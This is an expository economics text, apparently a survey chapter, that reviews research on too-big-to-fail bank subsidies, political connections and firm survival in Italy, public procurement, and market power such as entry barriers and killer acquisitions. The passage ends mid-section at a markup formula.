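After Lehman's collapse, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which was meant to make creditors rather than taxpayers bear the losses of a failing bank. Acharya and colleagues found that creditors still expected a rescue after the act passed. A later study, with data over a longer period, found that this expectation did decline.

Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, studied six of the largest US banks: Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. They used a *structural model*, which calculates what a bank's shares and debts should be worth from assumptions about how the bank fails. In the version that Berndt and colleagues presented in 2019, a bank's owners stop paying its debts once its assets fall to a critical value. The government then either injects enough capital to restore the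 bonds to their full value, taking all the shares in return, or lets the bondholders bear a loss. For the published study, the researchers fitted their model to the banks' accounts and to the prices of their debt, shares and share options. In effect, they estimated how close each bank was to insolvency and what chance of a rescue would explain the interest its lenders charged.

Before 2008, the probability that a big bank would not be bailed out was about 5 percent. It rose to around 10 percent after the crisis and eventually to as much as 20 percent, according to *Still too big to fail?* (2025), a summary from the journal's publisher, the American Economic Association. Berndt and colleagues estimate that the banks' wholesale borrowing, meaning what they raise from markets and institutions, cost roughly 170 percent more than before the crisis at the same risk of insolvency.

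A small fall in the chance of rescue can cause a large proportional rise in borrowing costs, because the spread is proportional to the probability of no bailout. The model implies that creditors still thought a rescue very likely after 2008, with an average probability of about 87 percent. The probability of no bailout therefore rose from 5 percent before 2008 to about 13 percent afterward. That is 2.6 times as high, so lenders should charge about 160 percent more for the same risk.

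The 87 percent is less certain than the direction of change, because the same researchers' estimates of how safe creditors felt differed greatly between versions of the work. *Still Too Big to Fail?*, an editorial by Duffie (2020) on an earlier version, gave a rescue probability of 65 percent before Lehman failed and about 20 percent in the decade after.

The 2019 presentation explains why the levels move so much. Big banks rarely default, so nobody has a good estimate of what their lenders would lose, and without one the researchers could not work out both probabilities. They had to assume the later one and estimate the earlier one from it:

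| Assumed chance of rescue after the crisis | Estimated chance of rescue before it | Change in the no-bailout probability |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67% | 33% to 70% |
| 20% | 63% | 37% to 80% |
| 10% | 56% | 44% to 90% |
| 0% | 49% | 51% to 100% |

The no-bailout probability roughly doubles in every row. The data provide good evidence about this ratio but little about the level of the probability. The published model uses more information, but its ratio of 2.6 is much closer to these earlier results than its level of 87 percent is.

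The method may also overstate how much the expected chance of rescue fell after 2008. After the crisis the big banks held much more capital but still paid higher spreads than before. Berndt and colleagues read this as lost faith in bailouts, but lenders may also have decided that big banks had always been riskier than their accounts suggested. The 2019 version allowed for a rise in what investors charged for default risk, but only in proportion to the rise at ordinary companies. If investors became warier of banks in particular, the method would count some of that as a fall in the expected chance of rescue.

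Banks' behavior gives the researchers some support. Duffie writes that before the crisis the subsidy was worth about 31 percent of the stock market value of the largest US banks, and that these banks became much less eager to grow when it shrank. He adds that no government had yet tried the new methods on an extremely large bank. Berndt told the Australian National University that the study ends in 2022, the year before the Swiss authorities arranged the sale of Credit Suisse, so the published estimates do not resolve that doubt.

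### In Europe, size at home matters more than size in the world

Deen and Dimitrov applied the same basic formula to 32 large banks in 13 European countries from 2008 to 2024. They measured the spread by the price of a five-year credit default swap (CDS), a contract that insures a lender against a borrower's default. The swaps covered *senior* debt, which a failed bank must repay before its junior debt.

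They tried two definitions of too big to fail. Under the official one, a bank qualified if it had appeared on the international list of banks whose failure could damage the global financial system. Under the domestic one, it qualified if its assets in 2024 exceeded half of its home country's GDP, the yearly output of the economy. A bank with €600 billion in assets meets the domestic definition in the Netherlands, but in Germany its assets would be only about a seventh of GDP.

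The two definitions gave opposite results. The table converts the researchers' coefficients into percentages, using the same arithmetic as for a hazard coefficient:

| What the comparison holds fixed | Spread of globally important banks, against other banks | Spread of banks above half of home GDP, against other banks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% lower | 64% lower |
| Whether the bank is based in Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal or Spain | 6% lower | 35% lower |
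| That, the bank's finances and the date | 29% higher, but not reliably different from zero | 31% lower |

The globally important banks seemed to borrow cheaply mainly because few of them were based in the five countries hit hardest by the debt crisis of the early 2010s. When Deen and Dimitrov compared similar banks, global status brought no measurable advantage, but domestic size did. The large domestic banks paid 75 basis points on average, and the researchers estimate that they would have paid about 110 without the extra support that lenders expected.

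This is probably because European rescues still depend on national governments. A government has most to fear from the collapse of a bank that dominates its national economy, whatever the bank's global rank. In the United States the same few banks are both globally important and dominant at home, so researchers can't separate the two effects using American data.

When the researchers estimated the cut-off from the data, 47 percent of GDP fitted best, close to the one half they used. With a cut-off of 10 percent, the advantage disappears, as one would expect when almost every bank counts as large. With a cut-off of 80 percent, the advantage falls to about 15 percent and is no longer reliable. Few banks are that big, so the drop may be noise. Alternatively, the comparison group may now contain too many protected banks, or lenders may doubt that a country can afford to save a bank nearly as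 large as its economy.

#### A guarantee is worth as much as the guarantor

Deen and Dimitrov tested that doubt more directly by adding the price of insurance against default by the bank's home government. Large banks had a smaller advantage when their government was less creditworthy. Their coefficients imply that a large bank's spread is about 39 percent below a similar small bank's when insurance on the government costs 9 basis points a year (the lower quartile in their data), 28 percent below at 22 basis points (the median), and 13 percent below at 69 (the upper quartile). The advantage disappears at about 160 basis points.

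This result is less certain than the main one. It weakens and is no longer statistically significant when the researchers control for the date, because the creditworthiness of European governments tended to rise and fall together. The result remains when they compare each bank with itself over time.

It may also explain why the European advantage grew after the crisis. Lenders thought a bailout of large domestic banks was less likely between 2008 and 2013, when several governments were themselves in trouble, than in 2024. The probability they put on a bailout rose from about 2013 and has stayed high since around 2016. The saving in basis points was largest during the crises, at more than 150, because all bank spreads were high then. As a share of the spread that a bank would otherwise pay, the saving is now at least as large as it was during the crises.

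This finding and the American one could both be right, because they compare different years. Berndt and colleagues compare the years after 2008 with the calm years before, when creditors took a rescue almost for granted. The European data begin in 2008, so they only allow a comparison between the crisis and its aftermath. European creditors' expectations of a rescue could have fallen in 2008 and then partly recovered.

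#### Two regulators' accounts of the reforms

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, concluded in its final evaluation that the post-crisis reforms had reduced the incentive to take excessive risk, but that some gaps remained. *Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (2020), by New York Fed staff in Liberty Street Economics, compares large banks with large non-financial firms and finds that the subsidy from expected rescues fell in the United States and Europe after the reforms, but not in Asia.

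According to the trade publication Finadium, the evidence in the evaluation suggested that big banks' funding advantage had declined since 2012 but was still larger than before the crisis. The advantage can grow even when lenders think a rescue has become less likely, if they also see more risk in the bank. For example, if lenders would have charged 50 basis points without support before the crisis and saw a 5 percent chance of no bailout, the bank paid 2.5 basis points and saved 47.5. If they would later charge 100 without support and see a 13 percent chance of no bailout, the bank pays 13, about five times as much, but saves 87. Whether the subsidy has shrunk therefore depends on whether "subsidy" means the expected chance of rescue or the savings on borrowing.

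### Canada, where nobody had been rescued

The largest estimates are for Canada, which has no history of government bailouts. In *Funding advantage and market discipline in the Canadian banking sector*, Beyhaghi, D'Souza and Roberts (2013) found that from 1990 to 2010 the six biggest banks paid on average 80 basis points less than small banks on deposits and 70 less on *subordinated debt*, which a failed bank repays only after its other debts. They argue that lenders have counted on an unspoken guarantee since the 1920s. After a major bank failed in 1923, successive governments arranged mergers for weak banks, and no Canadian bank failed in the Depression or in the crisis of 2007 to 2009.

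If they are right, a government can protect its banks for generations without bailing any out, and a count of bailouts would miss that protection. But the numbers are probably too high. The researchers divided each bank's interest expense by the amount it owed. Depositors may accept less interest from a bank with branches everywhere, even if they don't expect a rescue, a point Siegert and Willison raise. The six banks also held 93 percent of the assets of all domestic banks. The smallest of them was larger than all the other domestic banks combined, so there were no unprotected banks of similar size to compare them with. In a working-paper version for the Bank of Canada, Beyhaghi and colleagues say only that large banks "likely" have an advantage.

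Their more informative finding is that interest rates on the big banks' subordinated debt depended on how risky the bank was, but rates on their senior debt did not. Senior lenders seem to have felt safe whatever the bank did, while subordinated lenders were less sure that a rescue would cover them.

### Why the estimates disagree

Siegert and Willison review several other American estimates. Santos compared the five largest banks with smaller ones. Araten and Turner looked at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, and Hindlian and colleagues at the six largest. With the studies already described, the range is wide:

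| Study | Firms treated as too big to fail | Years | Average saving (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindlian and colleagues | Six largest US banks | 1999 to mid-2007 | 6 |
| Araten and Turner | US banks above $500 billion | 2002–2011 | 9 |
| Acharya and colleagues | Largest tenth of US financial firms | 1990–2011 | 24 |
| Deen and Dimitrov | European banks above half of home GDP | 2008–2024 | 35 |
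| Jacewitz and Pogach | US banks above $200 billion | 2006–2008 | 39, on large deposits |
| Santos | Five largest US banks | 1985–2009 | 41 |
| Beyhaghi and colleagues | Six largest Canadian banks | 1990–2010 | 70 to 80 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison group. Every study measures a difference between banks, so it leaves out any support that lenders also expect for the smaller banks. Suppose an unsupported spread would be 100, and lenders put the no-bailout probability at 0.6 for a large bank and 0.9 for a mid-sized one. The large bank pays 60 and the mid-sized bank pays 90, so a researcher would find a saving of 30, although the large bank actually saves 40. Siegert and Willison suspect that Hindlian and colleagues got a low figure partly because the other banks in their bond index were also big enough to expect help. Deen and Dimitrov say their estimate is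 a minimum for the same reason. Their 31 percent is relative to other banks, while the American 87 percent is absolute, so the two figures don't show that Europeans expect fewer rescues.

The estimates also depend on how size is measured, as the European results show, and on the type of debt. Araten and Turner averaged over all kinds of borrowing, including some short-term loans on which large banks paid more than small ones. Without those loans, their estimate rises from 9 to 15 basis points. The largest banks' bonds also trade far more often, and investors accept a lower yield on a bond they can sell quickly. Hindlian and colleagues argue that this could account for the advantage. Ease of resale can't easily explain the deposit result, though, or spreads that stop responding to risk.

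Estimates also depend on the years they cover. An average that includes 2009 will be high because lenders were frightened and the government was visibly rescuing banks. By 2013 big American banks may have lost their borrowing advantage. Lester and Kumar, using a method similar to that of Acharya and colleagues, got similar figures for 2009 to 2011 but found that in 2013 the largest banks paid 8 basis points more than others, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. However, they studied only debt issued by banks' parent companies. In 2013 the rating agency Moody's decided that investors in those parents could no longer expect a bailout, but it still assumed that the government might rescue creditors of the banks they owned. The subsidy may therefore have continued on the banks' own debt.

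Because of these problems, an exact figure would be misleading. For the United States before the reforms, most careful estimates of the saving fall between 10 and 40 basis points in normal years and are much higher in a crisis.

### Do large firms outside banking get the same discount?

Acharya and colleagues added non-financial companies to their sample to see whether large size cuts borrowing costs for all kinds of firms. They found that large size lowered spreads and weakened the link between risk and spread more for financial firms than for others. This difference between the two groups doesn't show whether large non-financial firms also have some advantage.

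Two studies in Siegert and Willison's review suggest that large firms outside banking also borrow more cheaply than smaller ones. Hindlian and colleagues found that size brought a bigger advantage among non-financial firms than among banks. However, they ranked the non-financial firms by revenue, and a firm with strong sales is likely to be in good health and to borrow cheaply for that reason. Santos also found a bigger advantage outside banking overall, but when he compared only firms with the same credit rating, the banks' advantage was larger, by 16 basis points among firms rated A and by 92 among those rated AA.

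Cheap borrowing by a very large manufacturer or retailer is weak evidence that its lenders expect a rescue. Its bonds may be easy to resell, or its business may be spread over many products and countries. Banks get an additional discount, and that part looks like protection. Acharya and colleagues found that size had a significant effect on borrowing costs for banks, but not for insurers or firms that trade securities. Unlike most companies, banks have creditors who can withdraw money overnight, which gives a government little time to consider letting a bank fail.

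Lenders may still expect governments to rescue large companies outside banking. The phrase "too big to fail" seems to have first described non-financial companies that received US government support in the 1970s, according to Siegert and Willison, and General Motors got help in 2008. If lenders expect such rescues, studies that use large companies as the unprotected comparison group, as the New York Fed did, understate how much banks benefit. The 2019 version of the Berndt model assumed that only big banks could expect a bailout.

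A low interest rate alone would not show that a large non-bank enjoys this kind of protection. Its spread should also barely move when its finances get worse, as happened with the largest American banks, and should fall on news that the government has rescued a similar firm. Its discount should also shrink when the government's own credit weakens, because a discount that exists only because the firm's bonds are easy to trade should not depend on the state's ability to pay.

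## Do politically connected firms live longer, and are they more productive?

Rescues and cheap borrowing mostly protect banks and very large companies, but political ties are much more widespread. Even a builder with sixty workers may employ a town councilor who knows which office is holding up its permit.

The fullest evidence on whether political connections help firms survive comes from Italy. Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2023), in *Connecting to Power*, matched records of firms and their workers with balance sheets, patents, local election results and the national register of local politicians for 1993 to 2014. They found that connected firms were more likely to survive and grew faster in employment and revenue, but not in productivity.

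### A politician on the payroll

Italian local politicians can keep an ordinary job while in office, and social security records show who employs them. Akcigit and colleagues count a firm as connected in any year when it employs at least one local politician, from a village councilor to the president of a region. This test is much looser than that of the 35-country study of bailouts, which required ties to national politicians at the top of a company.

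By this measure, 112,333 of 4.4 million Italian firms were politically connected at some point. In the average industry, about 4.5 percent of firms are connected, but they account for a third of employment because 45 percent of firms with more than 100 workers are connected. Some of that is chance, since a firm with 500 employees is more likely than one with five to employ a councilor.

Most of these politicians are minor figures. About 97 percent serve at the municipal level, and 35 percent of those with private jobs are blue-collar workers. In 63 percent of cases the firm's first tie came through an existing employee, so many firms probably never sought one.

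Even a minor local politician can be useful to a firm, though. After corruption investigations destroyed the old national parties in the early 1990s, reforms moved power to regions, provinces and municipalities. These governments now issue permits and licenses, run local services, set some tax rates and handle most of the paperwork that firms face.

The definition misses ties through relatives, donations or bribes. Some firms counted as unconnected therefore have political ties, so the measured gap between the two groups is probably too small.

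### What a tie does in theory

*Connecting to Power* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti, 2018), an earlier version of the study and a working paper revised in 2020, explains why a firm might want a political tie. It models red tape as a tax on labor. A connected firm escapes the tax but pays a fixed cost for the tie, such as a higher salary for the politician.

Suppose red tape adds 5 percent to the cost of every worker and a political tie that removes it costs €10,000 a year. In the simplest version of the model, a firm that would earn €105,000 without red tape earns €100,000 with it. A tie would save this firm €5,000, which is less than the tie costs. A firm four times as large would save €20,000 and buy one. The break-even point is a firm that would earn €210,000 without red tape. Heavier regulation lowers that point, so ties should be more common among large firms and in heavily regulated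 industries.

A political connection also keeps out some competitors. In the model, a newcomer with a better product normally takes the whole market. But if the established firm escapes the 5 percent burden and the newcomer does not, the newcomer's product has to be more than 5 percent better, so a product that is only 3 percent better never reaches customers.

Suppose half of all newcomers have political ties, and 60 percent of new products are more than 5 percent better than the old ones. Every connected newcomer then displaces a connected firm, but only 60 percent of the others do. The firm therefore loses its market and exits at 80 percent of the usual rate, although it is no more productive. Even some firms too small to gain from the savings on red tape will buy a tie to keep rivals out. They would not do this if every newcomer could get a tie, or if there were no red tape.

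The model also predicts that a firm will look less productive after it gains a political tie. Labor becomes cheaper, so the firm hires more people and cuts its price to sell the extra output. In the example, it ends up with about 10 percent more workers and 5 percent more revenue, so revenue per worker falls by nearly 5 percent even though each worker produces as much as before. A drop in measured productivity therefore doesn't by itself show that a connected firm has become worse run.

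### How much longer connected firms last

Akcigit and colleagues first grouped firms by the strongest political tie they ever had and plotted the share still open at each age. Firms that had employed a mayor or another high-ranking politician survived longest, and firms that never had a tie closed soonest. This comparison exaggerates the benefit because a firm that closes at age two has had little time to hire a politician. Long-lived firms would therefore have more ties even if ties did not help firms survive.

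The researchers avoid that problem in their main estimate by recording whether a firm had a tie in each year. The estimate uses nearly 26 million yearly observations and controls for firm size, local market share, industry and year. The table gives the hazard coefficients from the 2020 revision, converted with the formula from the first section. The last column gives the increase in workforce that would lower the hazard by the same amount.

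| Firm's tie | Hazard coefficient | Yearly chance of closing | Equivalent increase in workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any local politician | −0.088 | 8% lower | 24% |
| A politician from the governing party or coalition | −0.109 | 10% lower | 30% |
| A high-ranking politician, such as a mayor or a region's president | −0.275 | 24% lower | 94% |

The abstract of the 2023 article reports a survival advantage in the same direction.

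The coefficient on the logarithm of employment is −0.415, so doubling a firm's workforce multiplies its hazard by 2^−0.415, or 0.75. Employing a mayor is associated with about the same reduction in risk as having twice as many staff. Employing any local politician is associated with the same reduction as having a quarter more staff.

For firms that would otherwise face the US average exit rate of 7.5 percent a year, the differences in survival are moderate. Out of 100 such firms, about 46 would still be open after ten years without a political tie, 49 with an ordinary tie and 56 with a high-ranking one.

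Employing local politicians explains little of why large firms close less often than small ones. With these ties held fixed, a firm with 1,000 workers still has a hazard of closing about 85 percent lower than a firm with ten. Employing a mayor would lower the small firm's hazard by only 24 percent. The size effect may include other kinds of protection.

The estimate could be too high, because the model doesn't control for productivity, profit or debt, and politicians may prefer to work for well-run firms. A firm that is winding down also lays people off, possibly including the politician, so it may already count as unconnected when it closes. Controlling for size removes only part of this problem.

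But controlling for size may also hide part of the benefit. Employment grows about 3 percentage points a year faster at connected firms than at others, and the average political tie lasts 4.2 years. If the tie causes that growth, the firm ends up about 13 percent larger, which would lower its hazard of exit by another 5 percent.

### Faster growth without better productivity

Akcigit and colleagues compared the growth of politically connected firms with that of unconnected firms of similar size, age and assets in the same industry and region. They also compared each firm's growth in years when it had a political tie with its growth in years when it had none. The table shows the difference in yearly growth associated with a tie, in percentage points. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labor and capital combined.

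| Yearly growth in | Compared with similar firms | Compared with the same firm without a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +3.2 | +4.0 |
| Value added (revenue minus the cost of bought-in inputs) | +3.9 | +1.4 |
| Value added per worker | −1.4 | −2.8 |
| Total factor productivity | −0.8 | −1.9 |

Relief from red tape can explain a one-time fall in value added per worker, as in the model. The researchers estimate that the burden a political tie removes is equivalent to a tax on labor of 0.9 to 3.8 percent, so this fall should be less than 4 percent. But a firm that lost 1.4 to 2.8 points a year over the length of a typical tie would fall behind by 6 to 12 percent, which is more than this mechanism alone can explain. Connected firms may also invest less in improving. *Supplement to "Connecting to Power"* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti, 2023) reports that intangible assets, such as patents and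 software, grow about 5 points a year more slowly when a firm has a tie. Alternatively, firms may tend to acquire ties when their productivity is already slowing.

#### The leadership paradox

The researchers also ranked firms by employment within each narrow industry and region. The largest firm in a market employs the most politicians and files the fewest patents per white-collar worker, a pattern they call the *leadership paradox*. The market leader has about 0.3 more politicians and 19 fewer patents per 100 white-collar workers than firms ranked sixth or lower. Both gaps mostly shrink as rank falls from first to fifth.

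The figures for politicians are more convincing than those for patents. The patent comparison covers only firms that filed patents, so any small firm in it scores very high. One patent at a company with four office workers counts as a rate of 25 per 100. The leader may well file more patents in total.

The researchers get the same ranking when they weight patents by how often later patents cite them. They also get it across nearly 5 million observations of intangible assets, a measure that includes firms without patents. On that measure, the gap between the leader and firms ranked sixth or lower is modest, at about 3.6 percentage points of value added. Large American firms also innovate less for their size, according to earlier research cited in the working paper, so low innovation among leaders is not by itself a sign of political protection.

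### What the close elections show

To check whether growing firms simply hire more politicians, Akcigit and colleagues used close local elections, much as Akey did with races for Congress. They compared firms that, the year before the vote, employed a politician from the party or coalition that narrowly won with firms that employed one from the side that narrowly lost.

Italy held 36,513 municipal elections in the period, and 2,395 of them were won by less than two percentage points. The party in power won about half of the closest contests, as we would expect if chance decided them. Firms on the two sides had grown at similar rates before the vote and differed reliably only in age, by about a year.

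In the year after the vote, employment grew about 4 percentage points more at firms on the winning side than at firms on the losing side. The plausible range is wide, roughly 0.4 to 7.4 points, but the gap stayed between 3 and 6 points when the researchers varied the method. Growth in value added per worker did not reliably differ, though this estimate is much less precise and is consistent with anything from 7 points slower to 5 points faster. The test is therefore good evidence that political power helps firms grow, but only weak evidence that it has no effect on productivity.

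The register omits candidates who win no seat, so every firm in the comparison employs a council member. The gap therefore measures the value of having an employee on the governing side rather than in opposition. It is also little evidence of whether having an employee in politics helps at all.

The study also doesn't directly test survival, since its published results cover growth. However, a summary of an earlier version by the Becker Friedman Institute, a research center at the University of Chicago, says that firms backing losing candidates close sooner in markets where political ties are widespread. Closures could account for the whole employment gap. The researchers assign a growth rate of −200 percent to a firm whose workforce falls to zero, so if their sample keeps such firms, two extra closures per hundred firms on the losing side would produce a gap of 4 points.

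### When the patron loses

Some of the gap comes from harm to firms on the losing side. Firms connected to the losers of very tight contests did especially badly, according to *Connecting to power* in Microeconomic Insights. In the working paper, these firms grew more slowly than firms whose politicians lost by a wide margin. Akcigit and colleagues suggest that firms can prepare for a defeat they expect, whereas a narrow loss may leave a firm with staff it hired for a contract or permit it never gets.

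Only about 4 percent of the firms in close elections protected themselves against this by employing politicians from both sides. Employing politicians from only one side would be a strange choice for a firm that had deliberately bought influence, but it fits the finding that most ties begin with somebody already on the staff.

The risk is greater when the patron is a dictator. Fisman found that share prices of firms linked to Indonesia's Suharto fell on rumors about his health. Leuz and Oberholzer-Gee found in 2006 that after Suharto lost power in 1998, firms with close ties to him had trouble building ties with the governments that followed. They performed worse than other firms under the new regime and later raised more of their money abroad. Before his fall, they had been less likely to have securities trading in foreign markets, probably because they could get money on easy terms at home.

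Political ties can therefore keep a firm's yearly risk of closing lower for a long time and then raise it sharply. The Italian estimates average over 22 years in which local governments often changed hands but the political system remained stable after the early 1990s. A study that covered only a regime's good years would overstate how much ties add to a firm's life.

### Public contracts

Politicians might keep a firm alive by giving it government work. *Political Connections and Misallocation of Procurement Contracts* (Brugués, Brugués and Giambra, 2018) found that firms in Ecuador with ties to bureaucrats were more likely to win contracts that officials could award at their discretion. These firms also charged higher prices than unconnected firms for the same goods and services. Ties were also associated with higher sales, assets and debt.

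Government contracts seem to help firms survive. *Procuring Survival* (Cappelletti, Giuffrida and Rovigatti, 2024) compares Italian firms that narrowly won auctions for public contracts with firms that narrowly lost. Winners were more likely to stay in business, and the advantage lasted longer than the contract itself. The firms that survived were no more productive. The contract mostly replaced other income and did not make the winners larger. The researchers attribute the higher survival rate to easier borrowing, since banks lend more readily to a firm that the state has promised to pay.

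This study is better designed to measure effects on survival than the one on local politicians, because it compares closures among firms that were nearly identical at the time of the auction. But it measures the effect of winning contracts, and the winners did not necessarily have political ties. Together, the two studies make it likely that ties can extend a firm's life through contracts, but neither tests every step from ties to contracts to survival in one country.

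A contract may keep a firm alive without making it larger, so survival and growth need separate measures. In a 2015 study of Chinese television makers, Zheng, Singh and Mitchell distinguished the *buffering* effect of political ties, which helps a firm survive, from the *enabling* effect, which helps it grow. The Italian auction winners got only the buffering effect, while firms that employ local politicians seem to get both.

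It isn't clear how much of the Italian advantage comes from public contracts. In a 2013 study of Italian manufacturers with at least 50 employees, Cingano and Pinotti found that connected firms earned more revenue mainly because public buyers shifted their purchases toward them. Akcigit and colleagues found no relation between how much an industry sells to the public sector and how many of its firms have political ties. Both results could be right if contracts matter a lot to the larger manufacturers in the 2013 study, while the many small firms in Akcigit and colleagues' larger dataset mostly want permits.

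### Do ties only offset bad rules?

Some economists defend political ties as a way for firms to get around bad regulation (the *greasing the wheels* view). If a badly run office takes two years to issue a permit, a councilor who gets it approved in two months helps the firm, its workers and its customers. On the opposing *grabbing hand* view, politicians use their power to take from the public and share the proceeds with their friends.

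The Italian data partly support the first view. Akcigit and colleagues measured how bureaucratic each industry is by the share of newspaper articles about it that contain words such as "red tape" and "license". An industry one standard deviation higher on this index has about 44 percent more connected firms than average. The higher prices in Ecuador fit the second view better, because saving on paperwork gives a firm no reason to charge the government more than its competitors do.

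Even if political ties only cut red tape, they can do harm when only some firms have them. Akcigit and colleagues found that in the most bureaucratic quarter of industries, markets where the share of connected firms was 10 percentage points higher had entry rates about one point lower. They found no such relation in other industries. Their model predicts this, because a tie gives an established firm an advantage over newcomers only when there is red tape to escape. But this is a correlation, and something else about those markets, such as a dominant local employer, could both discourage newcomers and encourage ties.

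#### The aggregate estimate

In the supplement to the published article, the researchers weigh the gains from political ties against the losses for the Italian economy. They estimate that a firm and its politician share benefits of €11,348 a year, compared with an average profit of €300,000. From this they calculate that the red tape that ties can remove would reduce output by about 4 percent if every firm faced it. Connected firms produce a third of output and avoid this red tape, so ties recover about 1.2 percent of output.

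The loss comes from having fewer new firms:

1. The researchers estimate that ties lower the entry rate by 1.4 percentage points, which they put at 38 percent of entry.
2. New firms account for about a third of productivity growth, so growth falls by about an eighth, from an assumed 1 percent a year to 0.88 percent.
3. At an interest rate of 5 percent, that lowers the present value of all future output by about 3 percent.

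The net effect is a loss of 1.8 percent of output.

The loss depends heavily on the entry estimate, which comes from the correlation across markets and not from the close elections. If ties reduced entry by 15 percent instead of 38, the net effect would be about zero, so the loss would become a gain if less than about two-fifths of the correlation were causal. The 38 percent figure also implies an entry rate of about 3.7 percent a year without ties, but the average rates plotted in the working paper are about 5 to 9 percent. At 7 percent, a fall of 1.4 points is a fifth of entry, and the net loss shrinks to about 0.4 percent of output.

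Other simplifications make the estimate too favorable to ties. It assumes ties are valuable only because they remove red tape, so it counts any favor taken from taxpayers or competitors as a gain. It also leaves out any slowdown in innovation at the connected firms. The evidence that ties help individual firms grow and survive is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how much ties cost Italy.

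## How does market power protect large firms from better rivals?

A firm without political connections or special terms from lenders can still outlast a better rival if its customers can't switch to another supplier. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because the wide profit margin that keeps such a firm open could also come from unusual efficiency.

### Markets select on profit

Markets reward profit, which depends on a firm's prices and number of customers as well as its productivity. Revenue records alone can't separate these three factors.

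Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, got around this by studying eleven products that differ little from plant to plant, including white bread, ready-mixed concrete, gasoline, roasted coffee, cardboard boxes and ice. They used about 17,700 plant observations from the US manufacturing censuses held every five years from 1977 to 1997. The censuses recorded both the quantity each plant shipped and the revenue it earned, so the researchers could calculate its average price and separate *physical productivity* (loaves per unit of input) from *revenue productivity* (dollars per unit of input).

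Two hypothetical bakeries show why the distinction matters:

| | Bakery A | Bakery B |
|---|---|---|
| Flour, labor and energy per loaf | $0.80 | $0.95 |
| Price per loaf | $1.00 | $1.25 |
| Loaves per dollar of those inputs | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Revenue per dollar of those inputs | $1.25 | $1.32 |
| Profit on a million loaves, after $250,000 of rent and equipment | −$50,000 | +$50,000 |

Bakery A is 19 percent more productive in physical terms, but it loses money and closes. A researcher who saw only revenue would conclude that the market had kept the better bakery. Bakery A could have survived at its low price if it had sold 1.5 million loaves, so it fails because it has too few customers.

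In the real data, plants with higher physical productivity or stronger demand were less likely to close before the next census, but demand mattered much more. Demand here means what a plant sells beyond what its price and local incomes would predict. A plant one standard deviation above average in demand was roughly five percentage points less likely to close, compared with about one point for a plant equally far above average in physical productivity.

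Foster and colleagues argue that earlier research, which linked survival to revenue productivity, understated the effects of both efficiency and demand. Efficient plants tend to charge less, so revenue figures hide part of their advantage. Revenue figures also understate the efficiency of new plants. New plants in the sample were as efficient as old ones, or slightly more so, but they charged lower prices and had much weaker demand. An efficient new plant can therefore run out of money before it wins enough customers.

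Strong demand is not the same as market power, though. A bakery may have loyal customers because its bread is fresher, a difference in quality that a count of loaves leaves out. Concrete is a clearer case of market power. It begins to set within a couple of hours, so a plant competes only with others nearby, and a wasteful plant in an isolated town may be more likely to survive than an excellent one in a city with many competitors.

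### Barriers that hold off a better rival

The cost of entering a market can keep out competitors that high profits would otherwise attract, even more efficient ones. Suppose a firm earns $30 million a year in a market where a new plant costs $200 million and has no resale value. A newcomer could make the product 5 percent more cheaply, but it expects prices to fall once it opens, leaving it $10 million a year. Investors who want a 10 percent return need $20 million a year, so nobody builds the plant and the older firm keeps its $30 million.

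New firms may now find it harder to enter markets in the United States. The Economic Strategy Group's *Causes, Consequences, and Policy Responses to Market Concentration* (2019) describes work by Gutiérrez and Philippon, who found that newcomers no longer compete away high profits as they once did. In work with Jones, they blame rising entry costs, lax antitrust enforcement and lobbying.

Customers may also find it expensive to leave. If a company pays $1,000 a month for accounting software, and moving its records and retraining its staff would cost $5,000, a rival that charges $900 would save it only $3,600 over three years, so the company stays. The rival would have to charge less than about $861 to win it over, so the established supplier can keep the account even if it is noticeably worse run. A new company with no records to move would choose the cheaper supplier, so this protection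 is strongest in markets that have stopped growing.

Some firms control an input that every competitor needs, such as the only quarry in a region or the best retail sites. At crowded airports like London Heathrow, an airline that keeps using its takeoff and landing slots generally keeps the right to them the next season. A cheaper airline that wants to fly the same route may be unable to get slots.

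### Buying a rival to close its project

An established firm can also buy the competitor. Suppose a drug company stands to earn $100 million from one of its medicines. A small firm is developing a similar one and needs another $40 million to finish it. If the small firm launches, it will earn $70 million and the older medicine's earnings will fall to $50 million. The small firm would go ahead, since it would make $30 million after paying the remaining development costs.

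If the drug company owned both medicines, they might earn $130 million together. That is only $30 million more than the old one earns alone, so finishing the new one would lose money. The company would still pay up to $50 million for the project, because it would lose that much if the small firm launched the medicine. The small firm would accept anything above $30 million, so both sides gain if the company buys the project and abandons it.

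Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for such deals in the drug industry, where researchers can follow each project from its origin through clinical trials even if it never reaches the market. Their data cover more than 35,000 projects over 21 years, according to Smith School of Business' *Killer Acquisitions*. Acquired projects that overlapped with something the buyer already had were 23.4 percent less likely to continue development than acquired projects that did not. Because most acquisitions involve no overlap, killer acquisitions made up only an estimated 5.3 to 7.4 percent of all deals in the sample, or about 50 a year.

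The drop in development was largest where the buyer faced little competition or its patent had many years left. This suggests that some buyers were protecting their profits, since a wish to avoid duplicate work should not depend on competition or patent life. Other buyers may have dropped the weaker of two similar projects to save money, in which case patients would lose little. The deals also cluster just below the size at which US authorities must be notified, which suggests that some buyers planned them to avoid scrutiny.

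These deals could substantially harm patients. According to Smith School of Business' account of the study, about 5 percent more drugs would be in development each year without them. That figure doesn't include any effect on the number of new firms, which could be positive or negative. Founders and investors may start more projects if they expect a large company to buy them out.

The study measures what happens to projects, not whether the buyers survive longer. The share it reports is also specific to drugs, which have long patents and an expensive approval process. In software, for example, it is much harder to tell whether a buyer has shut down a product or absorbed it.

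### Have markups risen?

Economists who want to measure market power across a whole economy usually start from the *markup*, the ratio of price to marginal cost, where marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit. Company accounts don't report marginal cost, so researchers infer it:

markup = output elasticity × (sales ÷ spending on variable inputs)

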